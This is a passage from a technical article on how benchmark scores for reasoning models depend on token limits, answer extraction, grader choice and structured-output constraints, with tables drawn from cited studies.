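Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured how good such early answers are. They stopped Qwen3-14B at different points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. If a response had already finished, they used its written answer. Otherwise, they compared the probabilities of the option letters. On completed responses, comparing probabilities gave the same answer as the model had written at least 98.3% of the time.

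| Reasoning tokens allowed | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| no early stop | 76.8% |

In a larger experiment on the same questions, 18.2% of ordinary responses had finished with a correct answer by 512 tokens. When the evaluator also forced the unfinished responses to give an answer, accuracy was 59.7%, about 41 points higher at the same reasoning length. Much of that difference comes from questions the model can answer without any reasoning, so the difference would probably be smaller on AIME, where direct answers and guesses succeed less often.

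The partial reasoning did help, though. When Carlon and colleagues replaced it with reasoning about a different question, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 17.8 points.

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Broken Chains*, suggesting that incomplete reasoning misleads models. They measured how many tokens four models used without a limit, then allowed only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. On AIME problems at the 50% level, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with truncated reasoning at the 10% level, compared with 67% for direct answers.

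A simpler explanation is that many truncated responses contained no answer. Su and colleagues don't explain how they obtained an answer after a cut, and without a forced close, the identity predicts low scores. Their limits are also relative to the length of each kind of response, so a 50% limit allows far more tokens for a long chain of reasoning than for a direct answer. The percentages all fit a set of 30 problems, in which case DeepSeek's 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 correct answers. That gap is too large to be only noise, but it doesn't show that the partial reasoning did harm.

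The effect also varied greatly between models. With 10% of their usual tokens, Grok 4.1 still scored 83%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero. Grok may have shortened its reasoning, or its usual responses may have contained a lot of unnecessary text. In either case, cutting every model to the same fraction of its usual length does not restrict them all equally.

### Asking for less reasoning in the prompt

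Verma tested whether models keep to a token budget stated in the prompt. The questions came from GSM8K, and each result is an average over five seeds.

| Model | Requested tokens | Tokens used | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
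| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Both models went over the smallest budget and stayed well under the largest. Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems. Quadrupling the budget raised its reasoning length by 70%, so the request had some effect, but it was far too weak to guarantee a maximum. Accuracy hardly changed, which is unsurprising on questions this easy.

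On harder questions, the number in the prompt made even less difference. When Carlon and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B with budgets from 512 to 16,384 tokens on GPQA Diamond, the median reasoning length rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The model stayed within the smallest budget 1.9% of the time and within the largest 99.2% of the time, mainly because its responses usually fell between the two in length. The prompt as a whole did make the reasoning 12% to 17% shorter than normal, probably because it also asked for concise reasoning.

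Carlon and colleagues got better results with a different instruction, which asked the model to be concise and prioritize an early usable answer. Median reasoning length on MMLU-Pro fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens, and accuracy at a 512-token stop rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from responses that finished sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither response had finished. At a 2,048-token stop, the gain was one point and could have been due to chance. Prompts that mention a budget can therefore change a score slightly under a tight limit, but an evaluator who needs a firm maximum has to enforce it in software.

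### Effort levels under a limit

A higher effort level usually makes responses longer, so a token limit that is sufficient for low-effort responses may truncate high-effort ones. Carlon and colleagues compared the effort levels of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at equal reasoning lengths. For example, if a low-effort response finished after 900 tokens, they cut the high-effort response to the same question at 900 tokens, closed its reasoning and compared the answers. In all eight comparisons, low and medium effort scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher than high effort.

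This comparison favors the lower effort levels because they determine the stopping point. With a fixed stop at 512 tokens, they led high effort by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of that lead came from questions where the lower-effort response had finished and the high-effort one had not. Pairs in which neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. High effort could still be more accurate when it had enough tokens to finish, so an evaluator who sets a tight limit could wrongly conclude that extra reasoning makes the model worse.

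*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels on 1,500 tasks in which a model must locate a precise point or area in a screenshot. The table shows the average success rate.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not available | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
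| Grok 4.20 | 1.8% | not available | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 1.8% | not available | 1.5% |

Turning reasoning on raised both GPT models' scores a lot, but increasing effort from low to medium added at most two points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly worse at low effort than with reasoning off. Low effort changed 22 of its answers from wrong to right and 49 from right to wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.002$).

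The token limit also differed, at 512 tokens per response with reasoning off and 2,048 at low and medium effort. Medium effort had a separate reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, which left at least 1,024 for the answer. Low effort had no such budget, so reasoning could use all 2,048 tokens. Sacco and colleagues did not retry responses that ran out of tokens. Truncation may therefore explain part of Sonnet's drop at low effort, and counting the stop reasons at each level would settle whether it does.

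### Why the same limit is not equally generous

Models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so the same text can take more tokens in one model than in another. Suppose two models write the same 6,000-word solution. At 1.3 tokens per word, it takes 7,800 tokens and fits within a limit of 8,192, but at 1.5 tokens per word it takes 9,000 and exceeds the limit. For this reason, Carlon and colleagues treat token positions as directly comparable only within a model.

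Models also differ in how much they write. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-14B was still reasoning at 8,192 tokens in 18.7% of its responses, compared with 9.1% for gpt-oss-20b. A completion limit at that point would have truncated about twice as many of Qwen3-14B's responses as gpt-oss-20b's.

Evaluators can make the comparison more even in several ways, depending on what they want to measure.

| What is equal | What the score shows | Main drawback |
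|---|---|---|
| Token limit | accuracy within a fixed number of tokens | favors brief models and efficient tokenizers |
| Cost per question | accuracy for a given price | changes whenever a provider changes its prices |
| Plateau: each model gets enough tokens for its score to level off | what each model can do with enough space | hides differences in cost and speed |

With a budget of five cents per question, a model priced at $10 per million output tokens could use up to 5,000 tokens, and one priced at $2 could use up to 25,000. A company choosing a model for a product may well care about this comparison. The plateau score is better for claims about capability, because equal token limits can turn a difference in writing style into a difference in accuracy. Reporting the average number of tokens and the cost alongside the plateau score makes up for most of its drawback.

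### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about output limits concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. They took this as evidence of a fundamental limit in the models' reasoning, while critics blamed the test.

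Much of the dispute is about Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the solver first has to move the other $n-1$ disks out of the way and afterwards move them back on top. The minimum number of moves $M(n)$ is therefore

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

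The models had to list every move, so each extra disk roughly doubled the length of the answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

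At this rate, no model could list the solution for 13 disks within 64,000 tokens, however well it reasoned. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimated 8 tokens per move, which still puts 13 disks just over the limit. Willison's blog post *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* also described the puzzles as growing until models run out of output tokens.

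Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point for large puzzles and removed all cases above 12 disks from a revised version. But they replied that the models started to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only a few percent of the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A token limit can't cause a wrong move that early, because it only cuts off the end of the list. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Khan and colleagues state that the limit at around 13 disks matches the failure points in the Apple paper, but those points come five or six disks earlier.

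In a revised version, Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested instead that models may cut long answers short before reaching it. In one replication, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such a response would end normally, so its stop reason would not indicate truncation. This may explain some incomplete lists, but again not an early wrong move. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had intended the critique as a joke and called it full of errors. The critique's calculation for large puzzles is nevertheless correct.

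Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of steps without an error. Shojaee and colleagues had earlier put the method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

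Khan and colleagues also point out that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would let it solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but the solutions in its reasoning were almost all wrong at that size. The model must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew.

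Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of them and didn't fail completely until nine disks.

The critics were right about an error in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the original paper had counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too. The models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve, so neither the impossible cases nor the token limit accounts for that result.

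A completion limit therefore explains the failures at 13 disks or more, but not the collapse at seven or eight. The collapse at fewer disks doesn't prove Apple's broader claim about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues kept the claim in the version published at NeurIPS 2025, but they tested only models from early 2025, on four puzzles and without tools. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini a Python interpreter, and it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Shojaee and colleagues object that tests with tools measure something other than reasoning.

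### Choosing a limit with a calibration sweep

Verma recommends choosing the completion limit on a calibration set, a sample of questions kept apart from the final test. The evaluator raises the limit until almost no responses hit it and accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of its plateau, then confirms the choice on another sample. The evaluator repeats this process for each new model, prompt template, task or reasoning mode.

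A single run with a very high limit can often replace the whole sweep. The limit normally isn't part of the model's input, so a lower one would have cut off the same response earlier. The evaluator can store the length of each response and calculate the score at every lower limit afterwards. The table shows an invented example with 100 questions and a 64,000-token limit, where truncated responses count as wrong.

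| Limit (tokens) | Finished | Right | Highest possible score without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 61 | 55 | 94 |
| 16,000 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| 32,000 | 94 | 79 | 85 |
| 64,000 | 99 | 81 | 82 |

The last column counts every unfinished response as correct. At 64,000 tokens, truncation lowered the score by at most one point, so a higher limit is hardly worth testing. At 32,000, it could have lowered the score by up to six points. This method doesn't work for a reasoning budget that forces the model to stop reasoning and answer, because the model writes a new answer after each stop. Results from one effort level also don't apply to another, so each level needs its own run.

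The calibration set should contain questions as hard as those in the benchmark, since harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning. It also shouldn't be too small. If none of 50 responses hits the limit, the true truncation rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Some responses may hit even a very high limit. The evaluator should read the end of these responses, because a model that is repeating itself will not finish with more tokens. But if the model is still making progress, the limit is too low to support a claim about its capability. If the provider allows no higher limit, the evaluator can report the range of possible scores instead.

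Raising the token limit also adds tokens only to responses that reach the current limit. If 2% of responses reach a limit of 32,000 tokens, raising it to 128,000 adds at most 1,920 tokens per question on average ($0.02 \times 96{,}000$). For a model that already averages 10,000 tokens per question, quadrupling the limit therefore increases output by at most about 19%.

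## How the answer is extracted and graded

Even a response that finishes within its token limit is only text, and the harness still has to mark it right or wrong. It separates the reasoning from the final text, finds a candidate answer, normalizes it (for example by removing units and spaces) and compares it with the answer key. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the process as a function of the question $q$, the response $r$ and the key $a$:

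$$E(q, r, a) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r), a)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ picks the final answer from the candidates in the response, and $\psi$ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the answer key and 0 otherwise. A mistake in either function can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

### One response under several rules

Suppose a model has to find the speed of a bus in km/h, and its response ends like this:

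> Speed = 150 / 2.5 = 60. The answer is `\boxed{60}` km/h, or about 16.7 m/s.

The `\boxed` command comes from LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and many math prompts ask for it. The answer key contains 60.

| Rule | Extracted text | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 16.7 | wrong |
| Marker: contents of the last box | 60 | right |
| Phrase: from "answer is" to the next period | `\boxed{60}` km/h, or about 16 | wrong |
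| Number after the first equals sign | 150 | wrong |

The phrase rule treats the decimal point in 16.7 as the end of the sentence. If the response had ended after "km/h", the last-number rule would have extracted 60, and the phrase rule's output would have needed only normalization to remove the box and the unit.

Verma measured how much the choice of scoring rule can change accuracy by applying three rules to the same stored text from Qwen3-8B. The model had answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K questions once, with a limit of 512 tokens.

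| Rule | Right answers | Accuracy | Observed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 1,192 | 90.37% | found final values that came after the marker |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% | missed answers that were not at the marker |
| Loose phrases and equals signs | 720 | 54.59% | picked up intermediate arithmetic |

The loose rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and fell back on the last number if it found none. It gave 472 fewer right answers than the last-number rule, which did best on these responses but would fail on the bus problem. Verma's sweep of completion limits scored higher than all three rules for the same model, benchmark and limit, so the sweep probably used a different rule or prompt.

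### Letter probabilities on multiple-choice tests

Some harnesses avoid extraction on multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, as the original MMLU method does. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways.

| Prompt and scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat template, written answer, no examples | 77.20% |
| Chat template, written answer, five examples | 75.20% |
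| Plain text, letter probabilities, five examples | 75.80% |
| Chat template, letter probabilities at the first position | 21.10% |

The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing. A plain-text prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token is naturally a letter. A chat template ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, and many models then begin with their reasoning or a phrase such as "The correct answer is". The letter comes later, but the scorer still compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position. All four may be very unlikely there, and their ranking can depend on irrelevant things, such as "A" being a common first word in English.

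The gap between scores from written answers and scores from letter probabilities behind a chat template was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Because the gap varies so much between models, an evaluator can't correct a letter-probability score by adding a fixed number of points. Verma suggests several possible reasons for the variation, including how each tokenizer splits the answer letters, but did not test them.

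Letter probabilities can work for reasoning models if the scorer reads them after the reasoning has ended, as Carlon and colleagues did in their early-stopping experiments.

### Faults particular to reasoning models

Many open-weight models write their reasoning and their answer as one text, with a closing tag between them. The tag is missing if the engine cuts off the response during the reasoning or if the model omits it. Depending on its design, the harness may then treat the whole text as reasoning and find no answer, or treat it all as the answer and extract a number from the reasoning.

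When an API returns the reasoning in a separate field, a harness that reads only the answer field can receive an empty string if the model gives its result at the end of the reasoning and then writes nothing more. A self-hosted engine with the wrong parser setting can also put the answer in the reasoning field. Field names differ between services, so a harness written for one API may miss the text on another.

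Evaluators have to decide whether an answer that appears only in the reasoning counts. It may show that the model could solve the problem, but a user who sees only the final text doesn't get the answer. Counting it would also favor open-weight models, because evaluators can't search the reasoning text that OpenAI and some other developers hide.

Reasoning models often try an answer, reject it and try another, so a rule that takes the first match may pick an answer the model later discarded. Chen and colleagues cite this self-correction as one reason regular expressions (patterns that match text) often fail on long reasoning. Taking the last match usually helps, but not if the answer has several parts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer key is a set of four number pairs, where the model put each pair in its own box. A rule that takes the last box would keep only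 the fourth pair. Of the three rule-based checkers compared, one rejected the response and two accepted it.

A language model can also extract the answer, and it can make the same mistake. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, a review of 100 extractions found one clear error, in which the tested model revised part of its answer mid-response and the extractor kept the old version. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) avoids most discarded answers by having a second model check only the last 20 tokens of a response when a regular expression finds nothing. That is about 15 words, so an answer followed by a closing remark may be lost.

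### Regular expressions and equivalence checkers

Extracting an answer with a regular expression and comparing it exactly with the reference answer is fast and easy to repeat, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Until February 2025, models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, were expected to imitate example answers that began with "Final answer is" and ended with "I hope it is correct." The grader then converted the answer into a mathematical expression, but it could not match 1/3 with 0.333333, or "k = 1" with 1.

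*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on its leaderboard with an equivalence checker, a program that compares answers as mathematical objects, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. On 1,324 hard math problems, the average model got credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points, but the Qwen models' scores more than doubled and the DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. DeepSeek models typically boxed their answers, which the old extractor could not read.

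Equivalence checkers also make errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period or a new line, and tested whether four checkers accepted the results.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text rules | 95.2% |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic tests | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
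| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the answers, so naming the library is not enough to show how an evaluator graded a benchmark. With the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The cascade rejected no equivalent answers, but it crashed, timed out or otherwise gave no verdict on 12.7% of them.

The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, and for a key of 10,000 an answer of 10,001 is exactly that far off:

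$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 10^{-4}$$

When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. AIME answers don't exceed 999, so this fault can't affect AIME scores, but it could affect benchmarks with larger answers. Xin's rewrites don't occur at the same rates in real responses, so these percentages don't show how many points a model would lose.

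*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real responses to problems from four math datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference marks, which agreed closely with human marks on a sample of 1,000. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only about 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset.

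Huang and colleagues also found that Math-Verify missed more correct answers from the two reasoning models than from weaker models. They attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models solve, because the answers to those problems are harder to compare. A rule-based checker can therefore make a strong model's lead look smaller than it is.

Outside mathematics, rule-based checkers can reject far more correct answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Gemini probably accepted some wrong answers, but many answers were lists or ordinary text, which a math checker is poorly suited to compare.

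### A second language model as grader

A language model can compare a response with the answer key even when the wording differs. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared grading methods on responses from 36 open-weight models to 15 benchmarks. A large model supplied the reference marks, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. The table shows how often three methods matched these marks.

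| Benchmark | Regular expression | Qwen3-14B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 87.7% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

For the three math benchmarks, the first method used a regular expression to find the answer and Math-Verify to compare it with the correct answer. BERT-as-a-Judge is a small model with 210 million parameters, trained only to grade answers. Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model, did much worse. It matched the reference marks on only 50.2% of MMLU responses, compared with 88.1% for the regular expression.

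The AIME figures are less impressive than they look, because about 80% of the responses were apparently wrong, and a grader that rejected every response would have matched about 80% of the marks. The study also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so it provides little evidence about grading long reasoning.

Chen and colleagues included reasoning models in their study. They trained graders with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on responses from a range of models, then tested them on new benchmarks and on responses from models absent from the training data, including QwQ-32B. All the graders were more than 95% accurate.

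A grader's overall accuracy doesn't show how it will change a score, because rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones have opposite effects. Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, $f_-$ the share of right answers that the grader rejects and $f_+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then

$$M = a(1 - f_-) + (1 - a)f_+$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites error rates for two graders on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At these rates, two models with true accuracies of 60% and 90% would score as follows.

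| True accuracy | Rule-based checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Gap: 30 points | 26.9 points | 15.1 points |

Both graders shrink the measured gap between the two models to $1 - f_- - f_+$ times its true size. This calculation assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, but Huang and colleagues' results show that this is not always true. Under the rule-based checker, even a perfect model would score 89.6%. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe grading errors as a growing problem for difficult math benchmarks.

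Many language models grade better than this one. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of 16 small graders agreed with the reference marks 92% to 97% of the time on math, but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In an early test for *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of wireless engineering problems, switching graders moved each model's score by 3.4 to 9.3 points. The evaluator therefore has to keep the grader and its version fixed, just like the model under test.

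Model graders sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the response was only a punctuation mark or a generic opening, such as a heading for the reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A reasoning model can produce similar responses when it runs out of tokens, so the harness should catch empty and truncated responses before they reach the grader.

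The grader's verdict is also text that a program has to parse. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked seven grader models for a whole-number score, and some replied "7–8" or "well done". Fewer than 3% of each grader's replies failed in this way.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by grading every response with a rule-based checker and sending only the rejected ones to a language model. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. It also takes less compute than sending every response to a language model.

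An evaluator can estimate the remaining error by reading a random sample of the rejected responses. Suppose a checker rejects 200 of 1,000 responses, and 5 of a random 50 rejections are actually right. The checker has then rejected about 20 right answers, which lowers the score by about two percentage points. Gupta and Joshi cite a far worse case, in which an audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were right. If the grader is a language model, the evaluator should also read a sample of the accepted responses.

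### Whether format failures should count

Even recent models sometimes ignore a clear request for a format. In *QuickScope*, Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026) told models to put the final answer in a box and gave an example. With reasoning effort set to "none", 5.2% of GPT-5.4 nano's responses to a set of grid puzzles had no readable answer. The share was 9.3% for GPT-5 mini at minimal effort, which Lundy and colleagues attribute to wordy reasoning without a box. They counted these responses as correct so that format errors would not mislead their search for hard questions. *StemBind* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, counts unreadable answers as wrong.

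The argument for counting format failures as errors is that the format is part of the task. A program that expects a number in a box can't use a paragraph, even one that contains the right number. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, leaderboard user SandInTheDunes asked Hugging Face about the model's surprisingly low math score. Staff replied that the model had not followed the format of the examples in the prompt.

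Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is a useful skill, but argue that it should not distort measurements of math ability or knowledge. In their tests, Llama-3 70B put more than 60% of its math answers in the wrong format. Extracting answers with a regular expression understated its math accuracy by 30.4 points, but understated the 8B version's by only 5.4 points, a difference that reflects how the models write their answers more than how well they do math.

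The grader also causes many apparent format failures. Gemma-3 4B nearly always used the requested format when it answered questions about a passage, but it lost 30.8 points because its answers were too wordy for the text comparison. Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice tests, and 23.3 of those points came from responses in which the parser had found an answer. Counting these losses against the model would be a mistake under either meaning of a score.

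If a score is meant to measure capability, the stronger argument is for accepting any clear final answer and using the same grader for every model. A score for performance under stated limits should count format failures, but the evaluator should use the real application's parser, because a benchmark's own regular expression may be stricter or looser. An application that enforces the format during generation may have few format failures.

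Evaluators can also report accuracy with and without the format requirement, using the same stored responses. If a model answers 84% of questions correctly and 78% both correctly and in the requested format, format failures lower its score by six percentage points.

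## How structured output changes accuracy

An evaluator can avoid most extraction problems by having the model answer in a fixed format, usually JSON. JSON is a text format that stores data in named fields, such as `{"answer": 72}`. But the format can change which answer the model gives, so the same model may score differently in JSON and in free text.

### Three ways to get a format

The simplest way to get structured output is to ask for the format in the prompt, but then nothing forces the model to comply. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX from six open-weight models. On average, 55.7% of the responses were valid, compared with 92.2% when the engine also enforced the format.

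Many APIs also have a mode for structured output. A JSON mode is meant to produce valid JSON of any shape. A schema mode enforces a JSON Schema, which lists the required fields and their types. Google lets developers supply a schema as text in the prompt or through the model configuration. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, concluded that only schemas supplied through the model configuration seemed to be enforced.

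The third way is a tool call. The request lists the available tools and their parameters, and the model replies with a tool name and arguments. The serving software writes the list into the prompt and parses the model's text into a structured call.

### How constrained decoding works

Schema modes rely on constrained decoding. The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. At each step, the engine computes the token probabilities as usual, sets those of all forbidden tokens to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token $i$ is

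$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

Suppose a model is solving the clips problem, whose answer is 72, under a schema with a single numerical field. It has written `{"answer": ` and has these invented probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Resulting value | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotation mark | "48 + 24 = 72" | 70% | 0% |
| 48 | 48 | 18% | 60% |
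| 72 | 72 | 12% | 40% |

Without the schema's constraint, greedy decoding starts a text value and writes out the calculation. The schema forbids text, so greedy decoding picks 48, which is wrong. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this error, because the engine removes the forbidden tokens before it picks the most probable one.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, nevertheless prove that the constraint can't make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. The prompt, the preceding reasoning and the expected format must stay the same, and the format must allow the correct answer $Y^*$. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to that answer, then

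$$P'(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

In the example, $Z$ is 0.3 and the probability of 72 rises from 12% to 40%. But in the proof, any answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. A lenient extractor would also accept "48 + 24 = 72", which would make the unconstrained model right 82% of the time under random sampling. Whether the constraint helps therefore depends partly on how strictly the evaluator grades the unconstrained responses.

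### Why the order of fields matters

A model writes JSON fields in order, so putting the reasoning field before the answer field lets it work out the problem before it answers. With the order reversed, the model has to answer immediately, and the reasoning it writes afterwards can't improve the answer.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer first in all its JSON-mode responses to Last Letter, a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. Castillo found a similar problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically in all 100 random schemas that Castillo tried. Alphabetical order puts "answer" before "reasoning".

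Castillo renamed the answer field "solution" so it would come after "reasoning". With this and other prompt changes, the model scored 93.0% on GSM8K in schema mode, compared with 47.8% in the tests by Tam and colleagues. According to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, the API now keeps the schema's key order for all Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI's schema mode does the same, according to its documentation as quoted in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*.

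Field order probably matters less for a reasoning model that finishes its reasoning before it starts the JSON. It matters again if the evaluator turns reasoning off.

### The 2024 dispute

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% in free text, 91.7% in schema mode and 87.0% in JSON mode. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

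"Let Me Speak Freely?" argues that parsing errors were not the main cause of the lower accuracy with structured output. Only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON responses on Last Letter could not be parsed, yet the model scored about 38 points lower than in free text. Parsing errors probably did matter for Claude 3 Haiku, whose GSM8K score fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. About 60% of its JSON responses on that benchmark could not be parsed.

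Kurt replied to Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt pointed out that the study's free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing any fields. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to extract the answers. On one set of stored free-text responses, measured accuracy was 57% with that model, 35% with a strict regular expression and 61% with a more flexible one.

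Kurt then reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts.

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

These results contradict the large losses, but they are weak evidence that constraints improve accuracy. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so the four-point gain is about six more correct answers. Castillo, who has no stake in Outlines, found nearly equal scores on two tasks, but a gap remained on Shuffled Objects, where Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.2% in free text and 86.2% in schema mode. Prompts, field order and parsing therefore explain much, but not all, of the original loss.

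### Whether the request or the decoder costs accuracy

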